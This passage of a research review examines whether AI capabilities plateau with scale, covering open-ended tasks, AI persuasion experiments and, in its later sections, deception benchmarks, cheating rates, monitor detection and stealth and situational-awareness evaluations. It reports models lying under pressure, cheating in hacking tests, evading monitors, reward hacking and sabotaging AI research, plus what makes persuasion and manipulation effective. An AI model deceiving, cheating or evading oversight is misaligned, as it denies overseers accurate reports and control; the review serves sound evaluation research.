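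This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know whether a ceiling at a given amount of compute will hold for a few months or perhaps a year. It doesn't show whether a curve will stay flat as compute grows, because Zhang and colleagues compared the models in the period-by-period checks only within the range of compute that the older ones covered. The mathematics result also shows that a change in training methods can make a forecast based on compute alone wrong.

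### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

The largest current dispute about plateaus is whether models are improving more slowly on open-ended tasks, such as writing a research plan or a philosophical argument, than on tasks like programming, where tests make the results easier to check. One reason to expect this is that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, and it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined.

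Recent METR results support the idea of a gap. METR estimates models' "time horizon", the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's updated version found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at work requiring judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

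Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from METR's earlier results with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Task lengths doubled every four months on METR's original chart, so a factor of 33 amounts to about 20 months of progress at that pace. Naam also finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026.

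None of this establishes a plateau on open-ended work. METR's results show that models perform poorly on judgment, but the models could still be improving quickly. If researchers count an evaluation design only when it is good enough to use, models could improve a great deal before the count rose above zero. Naam does compare rates of improvement, but he compares real work with projections from a benchmark, and these differ in more than how easy the results are to check. Real work often depends on context that a benchmark task would supply, and companies may be slow to hand longer tasks to AI even if the models could do them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that people and organizations, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how fast AI transforms society.

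The best evidence on the other side is indirect. Task lengths in OpenAI's internal data grew, though more slowly than projected. Newsroom America also notes an earlier METR study, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. AI research involves plenty of judgment, so if that estimate is right, weak judgment hasn't stopped models from contributing a lot to it. But they could be contributing mainly to the parts that are easy to check, which would be consistent with a widening gap. The comparison with people is also a reason to doubt that models have reached a ceiling set by the tasks themselves, because if people score philosophical arguments better than models do from the same text, the text contains information that the models are not yet using.

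The possible causes of slow progress on open-ended work lead to different predictions. If training can't reward such work, progress should speed up once developers have a grader that experts trust. If models lack context, giving them the files and background an employee would have should narrow the gap right away. If the answers are largely a matter of taste, neither change will help much, and experts will disagree with one another about as often as they disagree with the model.

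## Persuasion: larger models and human opinion

Persuasion is a kind of open-ended work, and of all the dangerous skills, it has the most data supporting the claim that larger models do little better than smaller ones. Most of the data come from two very large experiments, one on short written messages and one on conversations.

### Short messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 messages written by 24 models on 10 US political issues. The study had 25,982 participants and compared people who read one of these messages with people who read a human-written message or none. The messages were about 150–250 words long. Twenty-two of the models had received the same post-training. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models at the time.

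A typical model's messages shifted opinion by 5.8 percentage points, and larger models were more persuasive. In the preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), the effect rises by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in size. The two titles describe the same line. It rises steadily on a logarithmic axis, and the researchers found no sign of a bend when they allowed for one, but it soon looks flat on an ordinary axis because going from 150 to 300 billion parameters adds only as much as going from 7 to 14 billion.

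The case for a ceiling rests partly on the finding that GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. This finding is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for the two commercial models, which would put them 4.7 points above Qwen1.5-7B on the fitted line. Each model wrote only 30 messages, and some were much more persuasive than others. Because of that variation alone, a comparison of two models would often miss a 2-point gap.

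Better evidence comes from what the larger models did differently. Hackenburg and colleagues gave every message a "task completion" score based on whether it was coherent, stayed on the assigned issue and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 had no estimated effect on readers, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once they adjusted for this score, the effect of model size shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant. Message length, readability, and emotional and moral language did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The two commercial models already had perfect task completion scores.

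A ceiling on the writing task would produce this pattern. The smallest models struggle to write a coherent paragraph for the assigned side, so extra size brings them large gains. A model that already does this every time can't gain any more in that way. A 200-word message also leaves little room for other advantages, because it can hold only a few facts and the reader can't raise objections for a better model to answer. No model significantly outperformed the human-written messages either.

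However, the researchers did not plan the adjustment in advance, and task completion is so closely correlated with model size that 24 models are too few to separate their effects cleanly. A perfect coherence score also doesn't show whether one coherent argument is better than another. The phrase "imminent ceiling" appears in the preprint, but the published version makes only the weaker claim that larger models "may not much increase" the persuasiveness of such messages.

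Readers' openness to persuasion on each issue may also have partly limited the gains from model size. On affirmative action, the messages had small effects and larger models added little, while on veterans' healthcare both the effects and the gains from size were larger. With only 10 issues, it is hard to know whether this pattern holds generally. The correlation between an issue's average effect and its gain from size was 0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.43 to 0.86.

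### Conversations

Models have been more persuasive in conversation than in short messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with 19 models. The persuasive conversations lasted an average of 7 turns and 9 minutes. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and the larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The results imply that a short message from either model moved opinion by about 7 points, even though GPT-4.5 probably took more than five times as much compute to train. This is consistent with a ceiling on how persuasive short messages can be, but doesn't prove one, because the two comparisons come from separate experiments.

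The relationship with scale depended on which models the researchers included:

| Models | Rise per tenfold increase in effective compute (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models given the same post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The third row is the closest the study comes to a flat result, but it is inconclusive. Its interval includes zero, but it also includes the overall slope of 1.59 and, barely, the slope of 1.83 from the controlled comparison. The curve would pass an equivalence test for flatness only with a margin of about 1.6 points, which is as large as the overall slope.

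A direct test did find a smaller slope among the developers' models than among the open ones, by between 0.13 and 2.76 points. The difference doesn't show that compute does less for the developers' models. They covered a narrower range of compute, roughly 360-fold compared with 5,000-fold for the open models, and had gone through different, undisclosed post-training. The researchers also had to rely on outside estimates of compute for the closed models, and errors in such estimates tend to shrink a slope.

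Four versions of leading models show how much this last problem matters:

| Model | Estimated compute ($10^{25}$ FLOP) | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 46 | 9.1 |

A line through all four falls by 0.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. Without the March update to GPT-4o, the line rises by 0.7 points instead.

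### Post-training against scale

In a head-to-head comparison, the newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. As far as Hackenburg and colleagues could tell, the two versions were the same size and differed only in post-training. At the overall slope of persuasion against compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to gain 3.5 points. Given the uncertainty in the slope, the figure could be anywhere from about 40 times to nearly 2,000 times.

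OpenAI did not make the change to test persuasion, so nobody outside the company can say which part of the post-training was responsible. The researchers therefore tried their own methods. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and this "reward model" selected the one with the largest predicted shift. On two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, the method added an average of 2.3 points. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations added only 0.3 points, which was not significant.

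With the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o, which took about 50 times as much compute to train. In a press release, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the University of Oxford took this to mean that people can fine-tune very small models to be as persuasive as the largest ones.

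That overstates the result, because although the small model wrote the replies, a version of GPT-4o chose among a dozen drafts of each one. Someone with only a laptop could generate the drafts but would need OpenAI's model to choose among them. The method is also closer to elicitation than to ordinary post-training, since it leaves the persuading model unchanged and uses more inference compute on each reply. The result does show that the 8-billion-parameter model could write considerably more persuasive replies than it normally gave.

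Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, came closer to testing a small model by itself. They used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which became about as persuasive as much larger models. But its audience was another AI model. Anthropic found in 2024 that models' ratings of persuasiveness did not match people's reactions well, so the result may not hold for human listeners.

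Other studies of AI persuading AI, including *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), also find that size is a poor guide to how persuasive a model is. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), models tried to change one another's answers to classification questions, and the result depended more on the listener than on the speaker. If human listeners also vary more than the models do, a study needs many listeners and many topics to find a difference between models.

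### Information as the mechanism

In the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral arguments tailored to the listener's values did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points.

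The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the study's conditions and 75% across the developers' models. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Inaccuracy was probably a side effect rather than a cause of persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

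This mechanism would explain why model size affects persuasion more in conversations than in short messages. A large model can fit about as many claims into a 200-word message as a mid-sized one can. In a conversation, a model that knows more and writes more can keep adding claims.

But the number of claims can't explain the whole gain. The reward model added only about 1.2 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at 0.3 points each would account for 0.35 of the 2.3 points they gained. The rest must have come from the reward model choosing replies that were better in some other way.

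In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave seven newer models the same instruction to use facts and evidence, but on average it made no difference. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, though it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. These points measure the change in the share of people who took the model's side, so they aren't comparable with the ones above. In the conversations the researchers analyzed, citing sources and numbers did not predict a larger change of opinion, while urging the listener to take some action did. The models chose these tactics themselves, perhaps in response to a receptive listener, so the correlations don't show what caused the change.

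The lesson about elicitation is more important for comparing models. GPT-5 had the largest effect of the four models in its experiment with the plain instruction and the smallest with the information instruction. The margins of error are wide, but a study that used one prompt for every model could rank GPT-5 first or last, depending on the prompt.

### Comparing generations and developers

In April 2024, Anthropic published the first well-known evidence that more capable models are more persuasive. It compared arguments of about 250 words from three generations of Claude, on topics where few people had firm views. Each generation was more persuasive than the last among both the small and the large models, and Claude 3 Opus's arguments were not significantly more or less persuasive than those written by humans. But the study included only five models, and a trend across generations can't separate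 the effect of scale from the effects of new data and post-training.

In Google DeepMind's 2024 tests, by contrast, Gemini Ultra was less persuasive than the smaller Gemini Pro on several tasks, although it was clearly the stronger model. One of the researchers thought the results depended a lot on factors other than ability. In a test where the model tried to get a person to click a link, repeating the request worked surprisingly well. The researcher doubted that either model had chosen repetition as a strategy and guessed that Ultra might have done worse because it was more subtle. The test also used very little scaffolding. If this explanation is right, the result reflects what the models happened to do more than what they could do, and telling both to keep asking would remove much of the difference.

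*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of only 0.02 standard deviations between AI and human persuaders. It also found no significant difference between groups of models. The estimate for GPT-3 models was 0.06 standard deviations lower than for GPT-4 models, with an interval from 0.25 lower to 0.12 higher. An entire AI conversation may move opinion by about 0.36 standard deviations, so this interval includes improvements from GPT-3 to GPT-4 that most people would consider large.

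When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for the topic and the type of conversation, the GPT-3 models appeared more persuasive than the GPT-4 models. The researchers estimated six coefficients from 12 results and warn that the analysis may fit noise. Their search ended in May 2025, so the newest model they included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues published a comparison of newer models with 19,145 participants across two experiments. Claude models were the most persuasive, followed by GPT and Gemini models, and Grok 4 was usually last. All of them were more persuasive than a human campaign advertisement, though a chat of several turns gives a model more time than a 30- to 60-second video ad. The researchers conclude that recent gains in general capability have driven a substantial increase in persuasiveness. Their experiments don't test this directly, because the newer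 models appeared in the second experiment, where the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view.

Grok 4 was in both experiments, so it provides a rough baseline for comparing them. On the minimum wage, all three developers' newer models did better relative to Grok 4 than their older ones. Claude's lead grew from 3.2 points to 6.0, Gemini's grew from 1.4 to 2.9, and GPT went from 1.0 behind to 3.8 ahead. But each of these changes has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the results are only weak evidence of a rising trend.

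### Manipulative tactics and their effects

A model could become more manipulative without becoming more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind Google's manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro. In experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, the model tried to influence people's views on public policy, investments and health supplements. In one condition, researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards.

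On public policy, instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. Both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the version told to manipulate had no detectable advantage over the other. It did have an advantage on some measures for investments and health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while attacks on other groups were associated with more.

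Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulation did not reliably predict its success. They tested only one model, so their study cannot show how the results change with model size. Results differed so much between topics and countries that a flat scaling curve for political opinions among Americans would be weak evidence about investment advice in India.

### Against expert human persuaders

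None of the results so far shows how much more persuasive than current models a persuader could be. To find out, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared current models with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Leading models from four companies and several groups of people each tried to change participants' minds about UK policy in text conversations. The human persuaders could earn bonuses. The elite debaters among them, who included four world champions, had also chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research.

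| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best laypeople from a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written instead. Afterward, they made 54% more checkable claims, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

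The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it match the debaters' usual message length and speed. Its messages normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. With the limits in place, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, narrow enough to rule out most of the original advantage. The limits also cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which fits the idea that its advantage came from the amount of information it could supply.

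This is good evidence that the format can hold scores down. The same models scored 4.2 points lower when they had to write short, slow messages, although their underlying ability had not changed. A researcher who tested several generations under those limits might well find a flat curve. The unrestricted AI also moved listeners further than the debaters did, so the debaters' score was not the upper limit on persuasion.

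The study by Hackenburg and colleagues provides very little evidence about how persuasiveness changes as models get larger. They didn't set out to compare smaller models with larger ones, and they told every model to rely on information, the instruction that had reduced GPT-5's effect in the comparison of newer models. If GPT-5.4 reacts the same way, they may have underestimated its persuasiveness. They did establish that in text conversations with strangers, leading models already persuade people better than trained humans do, whether or not the next generation improves on them.

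### From the laboratory to the world

The strongest reason to discount these scores is that people in experiments have agreed to pay attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested both open and covert persuasion. A single open conversation moved participants' opinions 0.36 standard deviations away from their existing views. In a field experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion about universal basic income had little effect, even though the researchers kept trying to put the arguments in front of participants. People who have come to a chatbot for something else may pay too little attention to a political argument to be persuaded by it.

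Persuasive effects also fade. When participants in the contest with expert humans answered the same questions again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. According to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behavior most. Information about the issue was among the best strategies for shifting attitudes and the worst for getting people to act, for example by signing a petition.

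In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a post for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of large real-world effects than to the experiments.

That position is reasonable but has weak points. Few visible effects could mean that few people have seriously tried to use AI in this way, and successful covert persuasion would be hard to see. The field experiment tested one topic and one kind of covert approach. People now have many open conversations with chatbots they already trust for advice, and these would be closer to the laboratory setting. AI can also influence behavior. When Hackenburg and colleagues had AI compete with professional fundraisers, using facts about what a donation achieves, people who talked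 with the AI gave away 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus. The stakes were tiny, and the effect on a new donation decision was undetectable four and a half months later.

Experiments can also underestimate how persuasive AI is. Linch describes an OpenAI test in which contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of posts on a Reddit debating forum. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on that forum, the accounts reached about the 98th percentile at changing users' minds. The two tests measured different things, and the forum's users go there to have their views challenged. The accounts also lied freely about who they were, a tactic malicious users would readily adopt but an ethical experiment would not allow.

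A flat curve is also less reassuring because the experiments differ from persuasion in the real world. If a nine-minute conversation is a poor guide to a model's influence in practice, it is also a poor guide to whether a larger model would have more. Outside the laboratory, a persuader has to get people's attention, keep it for weeks and choose whom to approach. Larger models might be much better at these things, and none of the experiments described here compared models of different sizes on them.

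### Which reading fits which finding

The same five readings apply to these results, and each suggests an experiment that could prove it wrong:

| Finding | Best reading | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The largest models' short messages do little better than mid-sized models' | Ceiling set by the format | The same models also score alike when they can write 2,000 words |
| No clear rise among developers' own models | Noisy data, with post-training as a second axis | The curve stays flat across a wide range of sizes with the same heavy post-training |
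| Gemini Ultra scored below Gemini Pro | Under-elicited models, possibly with noise | Ultra still scores lower when both models have the best known tactics |
| No significant difference between groups of models in the meta-analysis | Noisy data | Larger studies on the same topics rule out a difference of even 0.05 standard deviations |

None of these studies is best read as evidence of a plateau in persuasive ability. In the cleanest comparison, among open models with the same post-training, persuasion rose 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute, and leading models in unrestricted conversation scored well above the best humans in the same experiment. Results for short messages come closest to a plateau, but the limit there seems to be how persuasive 200 words can be.

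It is fair to conclude that persuasiveness increases slowly with scale. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model trained with 100 times as much would gain less than 4 points, and a developer could unintentionally raise or lower persuasiveness by the same amount through post-training. Model size is therefore a poor predictor of persuasiveness. A developer also can't assume that a new model is no more persuasive than the last one just because both took the same amount of compute to train.

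## Deception: ability, willingness and model size

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models to persuade, so the scores mostly reflect ability. Most deception benchmarks instead put a model in a situation where it could mislead someone and count how often it does. That count measures propensity, which can stay flat or fall while the ability to deceive rises. A model that tells an obvious lie in every run scores higher than one that could fool an expert auditor but never tries.

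xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) keeps the two apart, as Google and Anthropic do, with one section on "concerning propensities" and another on abilities that people could misuse.

### How often models mislead

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 1,532 tasks, each in two versions. In the neutral version, the model had to do routine work and report on it. The induced version added a reason or an opportunity to deceive, such as a threat of replacement, a reward, weak checking or a conflicting demand. Both versions had the same underlying facts, which the model could access. Another AI model, Claude Fable 5, judged whether each run misrepresented those facts. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

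The table gives the average deception rate across the nine models, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets. The capability measure for each kind of task is the closest public benchmark.

| Tasks | Neutral version | Induced version | Trend of induced rate with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% (2–24%) | 51.3% (27–81%) | Falls |
| Coding | 9.7% (2–22%) | 37.3% (11–68%) | Rises weakly |
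| Long tasks in which the facts change | 31.3% (2–58%) | 87.0% (48–99.6%) | Unclear, because many rates are near 100% |

With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so a weak trend is little evidence of a real relationship. In coding, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived in 68% and 64% of the induced tasks, while no other model exceeded 44%, so any trend in coding depends heavily on those two models.

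Five of the nine models deceived in at least 94% of the induced long tasks, so differences between them would be hard to see. The neutral versions leave more room for differences, but the pattern depends on the developer. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 all deceived in 53–58% of the neutral long tasks, although they differ in capability. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did so in 22%, compared with 51% for the lighter V4-Flash.

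Grok 4.5's results show most clearly that these rates don't measure ability. It deceived in 3% of the neutral long tasks and 99.6% of the induced ones. The same model did both versions, so its ability to deceive can't explain the difference. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues increased the number of inducements on tool-use tasks from one to four. Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, and its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%, perhaps because the more heavy-handed scenarios looked suspicious. The model also doesn't have to convince anyone in these tests, because the judge already has the facts and counts a clumsy false report the same as a convincing one.

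MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, separates lies from mistakes. The testers first ask neutral questions to find out what the model believes, then pressure it to say something else. Only a statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This shows something about models' willingness to lie under pressure, but larger models could still be much better at lying.

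A test of this kind also misses statements that are true but misleading. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 deception benchmarks, defining deception broadly enough to include unintentional falsehoods. All 50 test for false statements, but only nine test for leaving out important facts, and three touch on misleading through framing or emphasis. If larger models tended to replace false statements with true but misleading ones, most of these benchmarks would show them becoming more honest.

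### Mistakes that look like lies

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception where the prompt gave the model no reason to deceive. They gave 16 models lists of who can contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through the chain. In some questions a link was missing, so the correct answer was no. A shorter follow-up question in the same conversation depended on the same missing link. The "deceptive behavior" score is

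$$\delta = \Pr(\text{long question wrong and short question right})$$

The researchers treat the short answer as evidence of what the model believes, so a contradictory answer to the long question may be a lie. A second score, for "deceptive intention", measures whether the model does better on complete or broken chains. The researchers also ask every question in reversed form to cancel out any general preference for answering yes or no.

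Among the eight open models, which ranged from 8 to 685 billion parameters, both scores tended to fall with size ($R^2$ of 0.336 for the behavior score and 0.360 for the intention score). The correlation between size and the behavior score was about −0.58, but with only eight models, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.91 to 0.21. The data are therefore consistent with a strong decline, no trend or a slight rise.

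It is also unclear that the scores measure deception. Take a model that always tries to answer correctly, and suppose it gets long questions right with probability $q$ and short ones with probability $r$, independently. Its behavior score is then $(1-q)r$:

| Honest model | Long questions right | Short questions right | "Deceptive behavior" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at everything | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
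| Can do only the short questions | 50% | 95% | 0.48 |
| Can do both | 98% | 99% | 0.02 |

The score rises and then falls as the model gets better at logic, although its honesty never changes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the behavior score alone can't distinguish deception from failed reasoning, and treat only high values on both scores as strong evidence. But a model that carelessly assumed long chains were complete would score high on both without trying to mislead anyone.

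Their results for OpenAI's models fit this explanation. On questions with ten people, the behavior score was 0.62 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.27 for GPT-4.1 and 0.00 for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. All the models had to reply with a single word, so those without built-in reasoning had no chance to work through the chain. The score probably falls with size more because larger models are better at the logic than because they are more honest.

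### Cheating rates

Researchers have more data on cheating, which overlaps with deception when a model passes off a shortcut as a proper solution. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hacking tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which a model has to find a hidden code in a simulated system without breaking the rules of the task. An automated monitor read each run and flagged out-of-bounds actions. Every model analysed tried to cheat at least sometimes, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI suggests that the details of training, including alignment training, affect cheating more than capability does.

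A flat rate of detected cheating can hide changes in behavior, because it is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{detected rate} = \Pr(\text{tempted}) \times \Pr(\text{cheats} \mid \text{tempted}) \times \Pr(\text{caught} \mid \text{cheats})$$

Suppose a model is tempted to cheat only when it gets stuck. A small model gets stuck in 50% of runs and cheats in 40% of those, and the monitor catches 90% of the attempts. A larger model gets stuck in 40% of runs and cheats in 60% of those, but the monitor catches only 75% of the attempts. The monitor detects cheating in 18% of runs for both models, although the larger one is 1.5 times as likely to cheat when tempted. AISI tested its monitor on known examples of cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds. Comparing models of different ability would also require estimating how much cheating the monitor misses for each model.

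Asking the models about their cheating doesn't solve the problem, because they did not consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI adds that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, since more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

Cheating rates vary widely between current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's safety tests, includes rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In early December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Models from the same developer also differed. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, less than half the rate of Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

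A range this wide makes it hard to learn much from plotting cheating rates against model scale. If post-training can move the rate by ten points or more, a few models with unusual training will determine the slope. Post-training that discouraged cheating could also lower a developer's rate from 19% to 8% without removing any of the abilities cheating requires.

The choice of tasks also matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multistep tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and the lowest rate of taking them was 0%. This doesn't contradict AISI's finding that every model tried to cheat, because the two studies tested different sets of models. But a model that scores 0% on one set of tasks may still cheat on another.

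### Tasks that require deception

To measure a model's ability to deceive, researchers need a task it can complete only by misleading someone. The simplest such tasks build on the false-belief test from child psychology. A character puts an object somewhere, another person moves it while the character is away, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. Deceiving someone on purpose requires a similar skill, because the deceiver has to plan around what the other person will wrongly believe.

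Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the evidence on these tests. Larger models did better than smaller ones. GPT-4 performed about as well as six-year-olds on 40 newly written tasks and scored about 10 percentage points below people on another new set. Critics showed that small changes to the tasks could make models fail. In one variation on a classic problem, a bag with a false label is transparent, so the character can see what is inside, but GPT-3.5 still answered as though the label had fooled the character. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared once the prompt stated that people can see through a transparent bag. The models seemed to lack knowledge of the physical world rather than the ability to keep track of beliefs.

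Hagendorff (2024) extended the idea to deception. In one scenario, a burglar asks where a valuable object is, and the model must choose what to tell him. Earlier models could not do such tasks, while GPT-4 chose the deceptive answer about 99% of the time in simple scenarios. In harder ones, where the other person expects a lie, it did so about 71% of the time when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4 had already reached the ceiling on the simple scenarios, so a study that gave them to today's models would probably find a flat curve that did not measure current ability.

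Social deduction games test whether a model can keep up a lie while others ask questions, which is much harder than choosing one deceptive answer. In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara's 2023 text game, one player secretly kills the others, and the survivors discuss each murder and vote on whom to banish. O'Gara had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play against one another. More advanced models were more effective killers in 18 of 24 comparisons, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The advantage seemed to come from what the killer said in the discussions rather than from its other moves. Since the game assigns the role of killer, the result depends much less on willingness than a cheating rate does, although a model could still deceive less well than it is able to.

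### What a win against another model leaves unknown

A deceiver's success depends on its own skill and on the opponent's skill at spotting lies. The exam designers' formula applies here too, with the deceiver's skill as the ability and the opponent's skill as the question's difficulty.

Suppose each new generation of models gains one logit in both skills, while people's ability to spot lies stays the same. The last two columns show what would happen if people started out level with the first generation, or 4 logits better:

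| Generation | Wins against its own generation | Fools people who start level | Fools people who start 4 logits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| Second | 50% | 73% | 5% |
| Third | 50% | 88% | 12% |

Games between models of the same generation would produce a perfectly flat curve even as the models became much better at deceiving people. Playing every generation against one fixed opponent, or strong models against weak ones, would reveal the improvement, but neither would show which of the last two columns is closer to the truth.

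People also differ from AI opponents in ways a single number can't measure. A chatbot trained to be agreeable may accept a weak excuse, while a person may distrust anything a chatbot says or check the claim elsewhere. Anthropic found that models' ratings of persuasiveness matched human reactions poorly, which is another reason not to treat an AI opponent as a stand-in for a person.

AI systems have deceived people. Shi and colleagues cite CICERO, a program from Meta that planned betrayals in the board game Diplomacy, and GPT-4's false claim to have a vision impairment, made to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. Two incidents involving very different systems can't show how success at deception changes with scale.

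### Stealth and situational awareness

Google DeepMind has tested two abilities that a model would need to scheme against its developer, which means knowingly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the developer's while hiding it. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* (Phuong and colleagues, 2025) defines stealth as the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and situational awareness as the ability to work out and use information about the model's deployment. A model that fails these tests very likely couldn't scheme successfully, even if it were inclined to. In the first round, leading models passed 2 of the 5 stealth tests and 3 of the 11 situational awareness tests.

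In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 stealth tests and 3 of 11 situational awareness tests. The number of stealth tests had changed, so the stealth result is not directly comparable with the earlier one. In Google's test-by-test comparison, the model's scores were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, apart from a much lower score on one stealth test and notable gains on two situational awareness tests. Nearly all the models had 50 attempts at each test, so this comparison is fairer than Google's hacking comparison, where newer models got longer runs and better tools.

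This is the nearest thing to a flat result on deceptive ability, but there are too few tests to support a strong conclusion. If the tests are treated as a sample of all the situations that call for these abilities, a model that solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness tests would need a successor that solved at least 9, including the original 3, for the improvement to be statistically significant. With four stealth tests, even a jump from none solved to all four would not be significant. The 50 attempts at each test would usually reveal a difference of about 28 percentage points in the success rate on that test, but they can't show how a model would do in situations that the tests leave out.

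Outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, although it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with several steps. Sabotage draws on technical skill as well as stealth, so a model can get better at it without scoring higher on narrow tests of stealth. This suggests that flat scores on those tests don't mean every ability useful for covert harm has stopped improving.

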